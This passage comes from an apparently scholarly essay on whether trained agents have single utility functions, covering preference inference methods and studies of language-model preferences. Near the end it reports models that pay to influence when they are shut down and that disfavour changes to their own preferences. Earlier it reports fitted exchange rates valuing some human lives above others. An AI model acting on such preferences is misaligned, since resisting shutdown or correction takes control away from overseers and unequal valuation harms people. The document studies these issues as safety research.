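Here $\beta_i$ is the investor's discount factor, which is higher for more patient investors. The sum measures how far the investor's probabilities $\rho_i$ are from the true ones $\rho$. In complete markets, where investors can trade claims on every possible event, anyone whose index is below the highest ends up with almost nothing.

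Suppose the event is a fair coin toss. One investor knows the odds and has a discount factor of 0.95, which gives an index of about −0.051. Another thinks heads has a 60% chance and has a discount factor of 0.98, which gives an index of about −0.041. The second investor takes over the market by saving more, despite being wrong about the coin.

The index doesn't include the investor's utility function for consumption. Under fairly mild conditions on these functions, complete markets don't select among them. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that utility functions can matter when markets are incomplete, but then markets may also fail to favor investors with accurate beliefs.

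Every investor in *The Market Organism* already maximizes expected utility, so its results aren't evidence that markets weed out incoherent agents. The model does show that long-run survival can depend on patience and accuracy without depending on tastes. This gives a reason to doubt that competition would impose one particular set of weights.

Competition could still change an agent's goals in other ways. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an advanced AI might modify its own utility function to bargain better, make credible threats or resist blackmail, if others can at least partly observe the function. They think agents in very competitive environments might end up with nearly the same utility function. But they describe this pressure as acting on systems that already have utility functions, and it selects for goals that influence other agents favorably.

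### Which exceptions would remain?

Of the four exceptions, undecided trade-offs are the most likely to be removed. Training on a single score settles any trade-off that comes up often and affects the score, even if no one exploits the agent's indecision. If agents can revise themselves, a committee with vetoes has a reason to settle its undecided trade-offs, and an agent that plans ahead has no reason to keep them undecided. Market competition adds little pressure unless someone finds a way to profit from the indecision. Undecided trade-offs are therefore likely to persist mainly where the choices rarely come up or where developers deliberately preserve them.

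Strict priorities are more likely to survive self-revision. A taxi that puts safety first would reject any change that made it willing to trade safety for speed, since the change would probably make it slightly less safe, and no gain in speed could make up for that. Training on a single score tends to weaken strict priorities. If the score puts a finite penalty on crashes, a taxi that takes an enormous detour for a tiny gain in safety scores badly, so training will discourage the detour. But if the penalty is large enough to produce the same routes as a strict priority, training won't favor one over the other.

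Such a taxi can lose to competitors even if nobody exploits it. Exact ties in safety are rare, so it will keep giving up speed for tiny or imaginary differences in risk and lose passengers to faster rivals. Deliberate exploitation may be harder than it looks. Bales imagines a stranger who promises infinite value in return for £100. An agent that cares about infinite value would have to compare this offer with other ways to spend the money, and because the stranger may be lying, accepting is probably not the best option.

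A taxi that applies its utility to average returns would want to revise itself, because it can foresee that it will abandon its plan after the coin lands. By its own standards, the best revision is to make itself carry out the original plan rather than adopt an ordinary utility function over outcomes. This keeps its unusual attitude to risk and protects it from the pump. Training on an ordinary score would remove that attitude, because developers score each run separately and then average the results. Training the taxi to meet a limit on its average returns would instead select for the attitude. Competition would put the taxi at a disadvantage only if it failed to stick to its plan and somebody made offers that exploited the failure.

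A taxi with a nonlinear utility for each run's total already satisfies the vNM axioms, so it has no incoherence for these pressures to remove. If developers train it on that utility and let it remember its running total, training rewards it for using that total to maximize the utility. Training could still push it toward fixed weights if learning a separate choice for every total is difficult, or if the training score itself uses fixed weights.

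## Can an agent's trade-off weights be inferred from its behavior?

Training may leave a taxi with fixed weights, strict priorities or a nonlinear utility, and its developers can't tell which from a high training score. They can look at its choices instead. If they assume that it has fixed weights, they can often estimate the weights from those choices, but showing that the assumption is true is much harder.

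### What one choice reveals

Suppose the taxi can choose (5, 5), (8, 0) or (0, 8), where the first number measures timeliness and the second energy saved. Let $w$ be the taxi's weight on timeliness and $1-w$ its weight on energy. The options then score 5, $8w$ and $8(1-w)$. If the taxi chooses (5, 5), neither of the other scores can exceed 5, so $w$ lies between 0.375 and 0.625. If it chooses (8, 0), $w$ could be anything from 0.625 to 1.

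In general, choosing option $\mathbf{a}$ over option $\mathbf{b}$ leaves only the weights with

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}) \ge 0$$

and an observer keeps the weights that survive every choice. Good questions narrow the range quickly. After the taxi has taken (5, 5), the observer could offer it (6, 3) or (3, 6), which score $3+3w$ and $6-3w$. These are equal at $w = 0.5$, so the answer halves the range. But an observer who can't set the options may learn very little. A taxi that takes (8, 0) from the same three options a thousand times could still have any weight from 0.625 up.

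Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "corner weights" for the boundaries at which the best policy changes. All weights between two boundaries produce the same behavior, so Lu, Mannion and Mason count an estimate as correct if it falls in the same region as the true weight. This is sensible within one environment, but the boundaries move in another. For example, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 both select (5, 5), but they select different options when the choice is between (6, 3) and (3, 6).

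### How researchers estimate weights

Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from behavior to a reward. If the observer already knows the objectives, only the weights are missing. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the standard approach, which looks for weights whose best policy $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ has the same expected returns as the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$:

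$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G} \mid \pi_E] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G} \mid \pi_{\mathbf{w}}]$$

The problem has many solutions, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 excludes that solution but still leaves a region of possible weights.

Lu and colleagues compare their own method with two earlier ones of this type. The projection method, which Ikenaga and Arai published in 2018, picks random weights, trains an agent on them and checks whether its returns match the demonstrator's. MWAL, a 2022 method by Takayama and Arai, adjusts the weights in a more directed way. For example, it lowers the weight on energy if the trained agent saves more energy than the demonstrator did. Both methods have to train a new agent for each set of weights.

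The alternative that Lu and colleagues propose, dynamic weight-based preference inference (DWPI), does the expensive training only once:

1. Train a single agent that receives the weights as an input and can act on any of them.
2. Run this agent with weights from a fine grid and record the returns for each setting. In half of the runs, make it sometimes take its second-best or third-best action.
3. Train a neural network to predict the weights from the returns.
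4. Give the network the returns of a new demonstrator and read off its estimate.

Researchers tested DWPI in three simulated environments. In a version of Deep Sea Treasure, they checked whether each weight estimate fell in the right region. In the other two, they didn't know the region boundaries, so they measured error as the difference between returns under the estimated weights and returns under the true ones.

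| Environment | Objectives | Compared with the projection method | Compared with MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | accuracy 20% higher | accuracy 42% higher |
| Traffic | 5 | error 95% lower | error 98% lower |
| Item Gathering | 6 | error 75% lower | error 75% lower |

In Deep Sea Treasure, every DWPI estimate fell in the correct region of weights. The older methods did well on the two most valuable treasures, which are optimal for a wide range of weights, but poorly on those in the middle, where a small error in the weights leads to a different treasure. In Item Gathering, DWPI also correctly inferred one agent's negative weight on a rival's success.

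These results are good, but every demonstrator was a simulated agent built with fixed weights. The experiments show that DWPI can find an agent's weights when it has them, but not that DWPI would detect their absence. Lu and colleagues leave human demonstrators and nonlinear utilities to future work.

A single estimate can also suggest more precision than the behavior supports. A network trained to minimize squared error estimates the average of the training weights that fit the observed behavior. If the training weights are evenly spaced, its estimate for a taxi that takes (8, 0) will be about 0.81, though the choice shows only that the weight is at least 0.625. MORAL, a method Oliehoek and Siebert helped to develop, avoids this by keeping a probability distribution over the weights.

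### Using inconsistency as evidence

Random-utility models start from choices between pairs of options and allow for some inconsistency. In the most common one, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their utilities. For the taxi, let $k$ measure how consistently it chooses:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} \,-\, \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b})}}$$

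Suppose the taxi takes (5, 5) over (8, 0) in 73% of trials. This fits both a weight of 0.5 with $k = 1$ and a weight of 0.5625 with $k = 2$. A choice between (5, 5) and (0, 8) can separate the two, because the taxi would take (5, 5) in 73% of trials in the first case and 95% in the second.

So an inconsistent taxi's weight can be inferred more exactly than a perfectly consistent one's. The consistent taxi would always take (5, 5) from both pairs, which leaves every weight from 0.375 to 0.625 possible. The extra precision comes from the assumed formula for the noise, so the estimate may be wrong if that formula is wrong. Benavoli and colleagues point out that choices without noise determine a utility function only up to transformations that preserve its order.

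In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) infer both what a value such as safety means in a given setting and how heavily each agent weighs it. They tested their method on simulated firefighters and on drivers choosing routes through a network modeled on Shanghai's roads. The driving task was difficult because the values were correlated. If safety and energy savings always rose and fell by the same amount, moving weight from one to the other would change no choice, so no amount of data could reveal how the agent divides its weight between them.

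### What defeats the inference

*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) estimates a user's weights from demonstrations, comparisons or written instructions. It explicitly assumes that the user's preferences stay constant and combine the objectives linearly, but either assumption can be false.

The taxi that maximized the product of its returns had weights of 1:1 on a quiet day and 2:1 on a busy one. An observer who combined the two days by strict elimination would rule out every weight, and so would know that something was wrong. An observer who used a random-utility model would treat the conflict as noise and estimate a weight in between, which might describe neither day. Engineers also deliberately build systems with changing weights, such as the agents in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which get new weights at every step.

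An agent with a nonlinear utility can make some of the same choices as one with fixed weights. The smaller-return taxi takes (5, 5) over (8, 0) and (0, 8), as a taxi with equal weights would. But when it chooses among (3, 3), (7, 0) and (0, 7), it takes (3, 3). No taxi with fixed weights would do this, because under any weights that sum to 1, (3, 3) scores 3 and one of the other two options scores at least 3.5.

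Mistakes are a deeper problem, because an observer sees only the combined result of what an agent wants and how well it pursues it. Suppose a taxi takes (8, 0) over (5, 5) and (0, 8). Here are three explanations:

- It has weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and chooses well.
- It has equal weights but overestimates every timeliness score by a factor of four.
- It has weights of −0.8 and −0.2 and always picks the option that it likes least.

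All three taxis make the same choice from every set of options, so watching more choices of this kind won't help. The observer could identify the second taxi by correcting its forecasts, because it would then start to take (5, 5). The choices don't rule out the third taxi. A preference for simple explanations doesn't either, because reversing both the goal and the method of choosing adds almost nothing to the description. The observer has to assume that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Random-utility models include this assumption by treating errors as unbiased noise. DWPI can work with imperfect demonstrators because it was trained on imperfect ones, but only on errors of a particular kind, so a demonstrator's systematic bias could still make its inferences wrong.

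An observer who leaves out an objective can also infer the wrong weights. Suppose the taxi's weights are 0.2 on timeliness, 0.4 on energy and 0.4 on safety. A motorway scores (5, 2, 4) on these, in that order, and a side street scores (2, 5, 1). The taxi takes the motorway because its weighted total is 3.4, against 2.8 for the side street. An observer who records only timeliness and energy will conclude that the taxi puts at least half its weight on timeliness, when its weight on energy is in fact twice as large. If the two roads were equally safe, the taxi would take the side street, and the observer's prediction would be wrong.

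### Forced choices hide preference gaps

All these methods assume that the agent has weights to find. If it has a preference gap, the way the observer collects the data can hide it. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) write in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that learning from comparisons usually assumes a person can always state a preference or indifference. Researchers commonly discard the pairs she can't compare. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps such pairs but gives "equivalent" and "ambiguous" the same label, so gaps can't be distinguished from ties.

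Benavoli and colleagues' proof that forced choices make a rational person look irrational depends on how she picks when she has no preference. They suppose that she has two utilities and draws a fresh weight $w$ for each comparison from a distribution with mean $t$ and a small spread $\tau$. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the differences between options A and B on the two utilities. Then approximately

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1 + (1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right)$$

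where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A learner that sees these choices will interpret them as the noisy choices of someone with a single utility function and a fixed weight of $t$.

If her weight on the first objective has a mean of 0.55 and a spread of 0.05, she picks X = (4, 0) over Y = (0, 4) 84% of the time. At the average weight, X scores 2.2 and Y scores 1.8, a difference of 0.4. The options (2, 2) and (1.6, 1.6) also differ by 0.4, but she always picks (2, 2) because it is better under every weight. A model with the same amount of noise for every pair would predict 84% in both cases.

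Comparing the two rates can therefore show that her inconsistency comes from trade-offs rather than general carelessness, but not that her preferences are incomplete. Someone with complete preferences whose trade-off weight changes from day to day would produce the same rates. If her preferences leave some comparisons open but she always settles them with the same weight, her preferences will look complete.

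The misreading can have practical consequences. Benavoli and colleagues model a robot that can carry out its own suggestion, do nothing, or let a person decide. If the person seems to make errors and the robot treats its estimate of her utility as certain, letting her decide is never its best option. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that used a single best estimate never let her decide. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that if a rational person can report that two options are incomparable, no other action dominates letting her decide.

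Drago and colleagues build a learning method around this extra answer. The person can say that she prefers the first option, prefers the second, finds them equally good or can't compare them. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to $e$ raised to that score. With two objectives, the scores are

$$\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}, \qquad -\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}, \qquad \alpha, \qquad \frac{\gamma\,|d_1-d_2|}{\sqrt2}+\beta$$

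The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily she reports ties and gaps, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly she reacts to conflict between the objectives. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, the model gives a 94% chance that she prefers (5, 5) to (1, 1), and a 98% chance that she can't compare X with Y. If the options are identical, she is most likely to report a tie.

This richer model is harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in these cases has a convex loss function, so training may get stuck on a fit that isn't the best one. They also assume the number of objectives is known, because finding the smallest number that explains a set of comparisons is NP-hard.

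Even when someone says "I can't compare them", that doesn't prove there is a gap. Benavoli and colleagues also describe a person with a single utility function who can't tell two options apart if their utilities differ by less than some threshold. Suppose her threshold is 0.4, and her utilities for (4, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 4) are 2, 2.5 and 2.2. She prefers (5, 0) to (4, 0) but can't rank either against (0, 4), so the ordinary small-improvement test would suggest a gap.

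A second improvement distinguishes the two cases. If she can tell (3, 0) from (4, 0) and (4, 0) from (5, 0), then (3, 0) and (5, 0) differ by more than twice her threshold. No third option can be within the threshold of both, so she must be able to rank (0, 4) against at least one of them. The taxi whose weight on timeliness can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 ranks those three options in order but can't rank any of them against (0, 4), a pattern that blurred perception of a single utility can't produce.

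### Does all behavior maximize something?

Rohin Shah's objection about the twitching robot raises the question of whether any observation could show that an agent lacks a utility function. In his construction, any agent with a deterministic policy maximizes a function that assigns 1 to histories in which the agent always follows that policy and 0 to all others. Even the job candidate who pays the dean $60 for the contract she started with maximizes such a function.

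A sensible agent can care about its history as well as its final holdings. Grace gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler is back at the start with less money, but this isn't a money pump, because the traveler wanted the trip.

Grace accepts that coherence rules out no sequence of actions, but argues that it can still make some sequences more likely than others. She compares two parked cars. In one, a couple is happily sitting and talking. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settles their disagreement. Similarly, an agent with conflicting internal preferences, like her gym-buying assistant, may act differently once it resolves the conflict.

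This is a reasonable reply about how agents develop, but it relies on knowing something about their internals. Shah's point still holds for an observer who sees only behavior. The claim that an agent maximizes some utility function over histories is consistent with any behavior, so no behavior can be evidence for it. To make the claim testable, the observer has to restrict the utility function in advance, in one of several ways.

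One option is to require the utility function to be simple. With a fixed weight on timeliness, an observer can use a single number to predict every new choice between timeliness and energy. Shah's function needs a separate entry for everything the agent might do, and an observer can fill in each entry only after seeing the action. However, simplicity depends partly on the language of the description, since "whatever this program does" is a short phrase even if the program is long.

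Another restriction is to require the function to stay the same across settings, so that a utility function estimated from behavior on quiet days must also predict behavior on busy ones. The observer can also define utility over particular resources, such as money, energy and time. The candidate's trades then count as a loss, because no utility function that depends only on her contract and her money, and increases with money, could favor all three trades. Any of these restrictions might be wrong for a given agent, as the third would be for the traveler.

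### Tests that an agent could fail

With such restrictions in place, an observer can run tests with definite ways to fail.

| Test | Result that would count against a single number | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate weights in some environments and predict choices in others | The agent takes an option that no remaining weight would select | Fixed weights |
| Offer three options in pairs, many times | The agent reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | Any utility function over those options |
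| Improve one option twice, by noticeable amounts | The agent can't rank any of the three versions against a rival option | Any utility function over those options, even with blurred perception |
| Mix two options with the same third option at the same odds | The preference between the two reverses | Expected utility over those options |

The first test is the most demanding, because it requires the estimate to work outside the data that produced it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that inferring a reward tends to generalize better than copying actions, but that several rewards can lead to the same best policy. Those rewards start to give different predictions in new environments, but the observer must choose the new options carefully. If the remaining range of weights is 0.375 to 0.625, either choice between (6, 3) and (3, 6) is consistent with it, so that pair can narrow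 the estimate but can't refute it. Offering (3, 3), (7, 0) and (0, 7) can refute it, because an agent with any weight in the range would reject (3, 3).

The smaller-return taxi fails this test but passes the other three if it applies its utility function to each run, because it has a utility function but no fixed weights. A taxi that applies the same function to average returns also fails the fourth test, because it violates independence.

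In the last three tests, the observer must also decide beforehand which outcomes count as the same. Otherwise, a defender of the single-number view could explain away any failure by redescribing those outcomes as different. Some agents may care about these differences, but the defender should then have to say which ones matter before the next set of choices, and predict what the agent will do.

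## What do trained agents' choices show?

Researchers have run some of these tests on trained systems, mostly large language models. When a larger model only has to say which of two outcomes it prefers, a single utility function predicts most of its answers. This is good evidence that a scalar utility function can represent its answers, but weak evidence that its preferences are complete or that it acts on them.

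### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 18 open-weight and five proprietary models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, all from 2024. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They usually ran each prompt ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias toward one letter.

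Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about a sample, focusing on pairs that looked close or that involved outcomes they had rarely compared. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a random-utility model in which each outcome's utility varies around its own mean with its own variance. If the means of two outcomes differ by $d$ and their variances sum to $v$, the predicted probability of choosing the one with the higher mean is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{v})$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function.

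They measured capability by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and found that several signs of coherence increased with it.

| Property | Measure | Trend with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | how decisively the model chooses | rises |
| Transitivity | chance that three random outcomes form a cycle | falls, to below 1% in the largest models |
| A single utility | how well fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fitting | rises |
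| Expected utility | gap between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its outcomes | shrinks |
| Maximization | share of free-form answers that name the outcome with the highest utility | rises, to above 60% in the largest models |

The result on cycles is the most convincing, because random choices would form cycles in a quarter of all triples, whereas the observed rate is below 1%.

The measure of completeness is much weaker because the prompt forces a choice, which can hide gaps in the model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness alone doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent or random.

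The lotteries come closest to testing independence. Some were explicit, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Others left the model to judge the odds, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, whose utility should roughly match the average over the possible candidates. Averaging utilities requires knowing how far apart they are, and here those distances are inferred from how consistently the model chooses between options. The test therefore depends on the formula assumed for noise in the model's choices as well as on its attitude to risk. Even if the average error is small, some preferences could still reverse when both options are mixed with the same third option.

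Two other experiments bear on the scalar-reward representation. In the first, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. One starting state might lead to the good end state 70% of the time and the other 20%. A reward on the end states explained the utilities of the starting states better in larger models than in smaller ones. The fit was poor when the odds were unrealistic, for example when hard work made a promotion less likely. But the agent receives no reward before the end state, so this test can't detect preferences that depend on past rewards, such as those of the smaller-return taxi.

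In the second experiment, models chose between $1,000 now and another sum after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices fitted an exponential discount curve poorly but closely fitted a hyperbolic one, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by $1 + 0.1n$ for a wait of $n$ months. It prefers $1,000 today to $1,080 next month, because it values the later sum at $982. But it values $1,000 in twelve months at $455 and $1,080 in thirteen months at $470, so it prefers to wait. If it applied the same curve afresh each month, it would reverse its preference a year later, as Pitis's procrastinator does, and no Markov reward with a single discount factor would fit its choices. The experiment covered only choices made now, so it didn't show GPT-4o reversing its preferences. The main analysis also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

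### Ten lives for one

The most widely alarming results in *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of various goods, including human lives, and fitted a curve for the utility of $N$ units of each good $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

"Utility Engineering" compared utility curves and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The paper notes that the same model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

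These rates can change with quantity, so they aren't fixed weights. Suppose two goods have the same $b$, but $a$ is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. One unit of the first then equals one unit of the second, while ten units of the second equal a hundred of the first. A single rate holds at every quantity only if the two curves have the same slope. Each outcome also contained only one kind of good, so the models never chose between mixtures, unlike the taxi, which compares (4, 0) with (1, 1). The exchange rates are therefore evidence about a scalar utility, and the fitted curves are, if anything, evidence against a fixed-weight representation.

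The exchange rates summarize GPT-4o's answers to many hypothetical questions, and the model might behave differently if it had to allocate real medical supplies.

### Ties, gaps and the letter A

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues think this is how models express indifference when they have to pick a letter. They found that averaging over both orders, which turns such answers into an even split, made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate across many models.

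That supports averaging, but a model with a preference gap could answer in the same way. The Thurstonian model can also fit a gap quite well. Let X = (4, 0) have a mean utility of 2 and X⁺ = (5, 0) a mean of 2.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Let Y = (0, 4) have a mean of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 3. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Choice | Probability |
|---|---|
| X⁺ over X | more than 99.9% |
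| X⁺ over Y | 53% |
| X over Y | 47% |

This is almost exactly the pattern that the small-improvement test is designed to detect, yet the fitted model gives each option a mean utility and treats the remaining variation as noise. A good fit can't rule out preference gaps if the fitted model can count them as noise. Letting the agent answer "I can't compare them", as Drago and colleagues do with people, would give it a way to report a gap, and improving one option twice would help check that report.

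### Does the single utility survive?

Newer models also rank outcomes consistently. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven of them: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus. It fitted utilities for each model separately on four topics, which were religion, animals, countries and policy. The 28 fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case, and the models passed checks for transitivity. The small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 93.6%, so larger models have little room to do better.

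This 94.4% accuracy also limits how many preference gaps a model could be settling at random. The fitted utilities could predict only half of those choices, so such gaps can make up at most about 11% of the held-out pairs. The accuracy doesn't limit gaps that a model always settles in the same way.

The replication fitted each kind of outcome separately, so it doesn't show that a model uses one scale to weigh policies against animals. Whether a model does so is the more important question for a multi-objective agent. The fitted rankings may not guide action, either. The study then used them in behavioral experiments, and it reports a "utility-behavior gap" in its subtitle.

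Models' preferences held up under changes in wording in one study, but their answers shifted in another. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, changed the option labels and placed them after long passages of software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which asks models to rate moral statements from 1 to 7, found that the ratings differed significantly between versions of the prompt (p = 0.022). To compensate, it reverses the scale in some versions and averages the results.

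Averaging a model's choices across prompts that list the options in different orders gives a more stable result, but a model in use sees one prompt with one order. If it picks "A" in both orders of a two-option question, the average is an even split between the options, even though the model chose one of them each time.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) examines this problem by looking at the scores behind a model's choice. A language model gives each possible next token, a word or part of one, a score $z$. If it has to answer with a single token, it picks option $i$ with probability

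$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This is the formula of a random-utility model that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1972, with the scores as utilities. A language model's choices from any single menu therefore automatically fit a utility function. The fit is informative only when the same options appear on other menus, where their scores could change.

The study found that models were coherent about the economic content of their choices but didn't always ignore irrelevant features of the menu. Within those limits, their estimated attitudes to risk differed by a factor of nearly four between model families. The study doesn't show whether the same preferences persist when a model deliberates before answering. This is a serious limitation for predicting agents, because an agent may answer differently after reasoning through a problem than it would immediately.

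So a single utility still summarizes forced choices well, particularly after averaging over irrelevant features. The evidence that models maximize it is much weaker. *Utility Engineering* tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-ranked outcome in just over 60% of cases. That is well above chance when there are many possible answers, but the ranking doesn't explain a large share of the choices.

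The utility is also easy to change. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 questions to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They also found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, but they say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

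The trend also doesn't show that models became coherent by avoiding losses, since they lost nothing by answering inconsistently. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had increasingly similar utilities, and suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. Imitating the same human writing might make models' rankings more orderly as well as more alike. If so, we can learn little from the trend about what an agent would do once its inconsistencies led to losses.

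### Betting against a model's forecasts

Language models can have consistent preferences and still give inconsistent probabilities. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) looks for sets of bets that would guarantee a profit against a model's probabilities. In the baseline test, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 forecasting questions for each of 100 stock-days (one company's shares on one date).

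The average guaranteed profit was 0.2067% of the total stake, or about $2.07 for every $1,000. It was at least 0.1% on 48 of the stock-days, at least 0.5% on 15 and at least 1% on six. Rounding can't explain this, because the model gave its answers to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision could create a profit of at most five cents per $1,000. The size of the problem varied across the 15 models in the study.

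These violations are real but small, and a bettor could profit from them only if the model accepted bets at its stated probabilities. Like any Dutch book, the test concerns beliefs, so it doesn't support or refute any of the three representations of a multi-objective agent's preferences.

### Training a gap on purpose

Developers can try to create gaps in a model's preferences instead of searching for them in a finished model. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, for the shutdown proposal that Petersen's work supports. They want an agent to have preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. They define an agent as preferring X to Y if it always picks X, and as lacking a preference if it picks between them at random.

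Their agents move around small grids, collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Each agent plays the same grid many times, in rounds that it can't tell apart. A coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

$i$ is the number of the round, $a$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as in this one, and $k$ is the number of lengths available. The divisor $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a round of that length. Since $\lambda$ is below 1, choosing the same length repeatedly lowers the reward.

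In an example with two rounds, two possible lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, an agent that always collects everything it can receives a reward of 1 in the first round. In the second, it receives 0.949 if it repeats the length and 1.054 if it switches.

| Policy | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Always choose the same length | 1.949 |
| Toss a fair coin in each round | 2.001 |
| Switch in the second round | 2.054 |

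Switching between lengths earns the most reward, but an agent that can't tell the rounds apart can't plan to switch, so it does best by choosing a length at random. Thornley and colleagues prove in general that the best policies for this reward choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible in each.

Agents receive two scores, usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if it always picks the same one and 1 if it splits evenly between two. In the main gridworld, ten agents trained on an ordinary reward averaged 0.94 for usefulness and 0.20 for neutrality. An agent that picks the rarer length 3% of the time would get about the same neutrality score. Ten agents trained with the new reward averaged 0.90 for usefulness and 0.99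 for neutrality, and learned about as quickly.

These agents stored a separate policy for each situation in one small grid, so the experiment didn't test whether the pattern would carry over to new situations. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026) trained neural networks with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids that weren't used in training. They also fine-tuned language models on written versions of the task. In one prompt, the model can reach a coin worth 2, but it can reach a coin worth 4 only if it presses the button.

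| System trained for neutrality | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, new grids | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model, new prompts | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The PPO and A2C agents were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained on an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random helped prevent them from overfitting to the training grids.

Random choice alone doesn't prove that an agent has a gap, since an indifferent agent might also choose randomly. In another experiment, Thornley and colleagues kept one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, whereas an indifferent agent would switch to the better option after any improvement. But they trained new agents for each value, so no single agent faced both the original option and the improved one. The later results are stronger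 evidence of a gap, because the same network kept mixing lengths across many different grids.

Whether these agents lack a scalar utility depends on what counts as an outcome. Thornley and colleagues correctly say that no real-valued utility can represent the agents' incomplete preferences over single runs. Over a whole series of runs, though, the agent's best policy maximizes the expected sum of a scalar reward that favors variety. The experiments therefore show that training on a scalar reward can produce incomplete preferences over single runs, where they matter for shutdown.

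The gaps can lower the total value an agent collects. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares an agent only with others that chose the same length. In the example with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent presses the button and gets 4, while a neutral agent averages 3, yet both score 1.0. If the second coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would average 201 instead of 400 and still score 1.0. Thorstad points out that the loss can grow without limit.

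He is right about the lost coins, and Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. But the loss doesn't show that the agent is incoherent, because by its own preferences it gives up nothing when it takes the shorter run. The developers lose the coins, so they have to decide whether easier shutdown is worth the loss.

For the proposal to work, an agent that picks lengths at random must also refuse to give anything up to control them. Cullen and colleagues tested this with prompts in which a language model could give something up to influence when shutdown occurs. The two models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to their summary, *Towards shutdownable agents*.

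| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: average chance of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Llama: average chance of influencing shutdown | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Qwen: share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Llama: share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.53 | 0.00 |

This is encouraging because the training never covered such choices. But a perfectly neutral agent would never pay, and these models paid between a fifth and a third of the time. An agent that acts many times would have many chances to pay.

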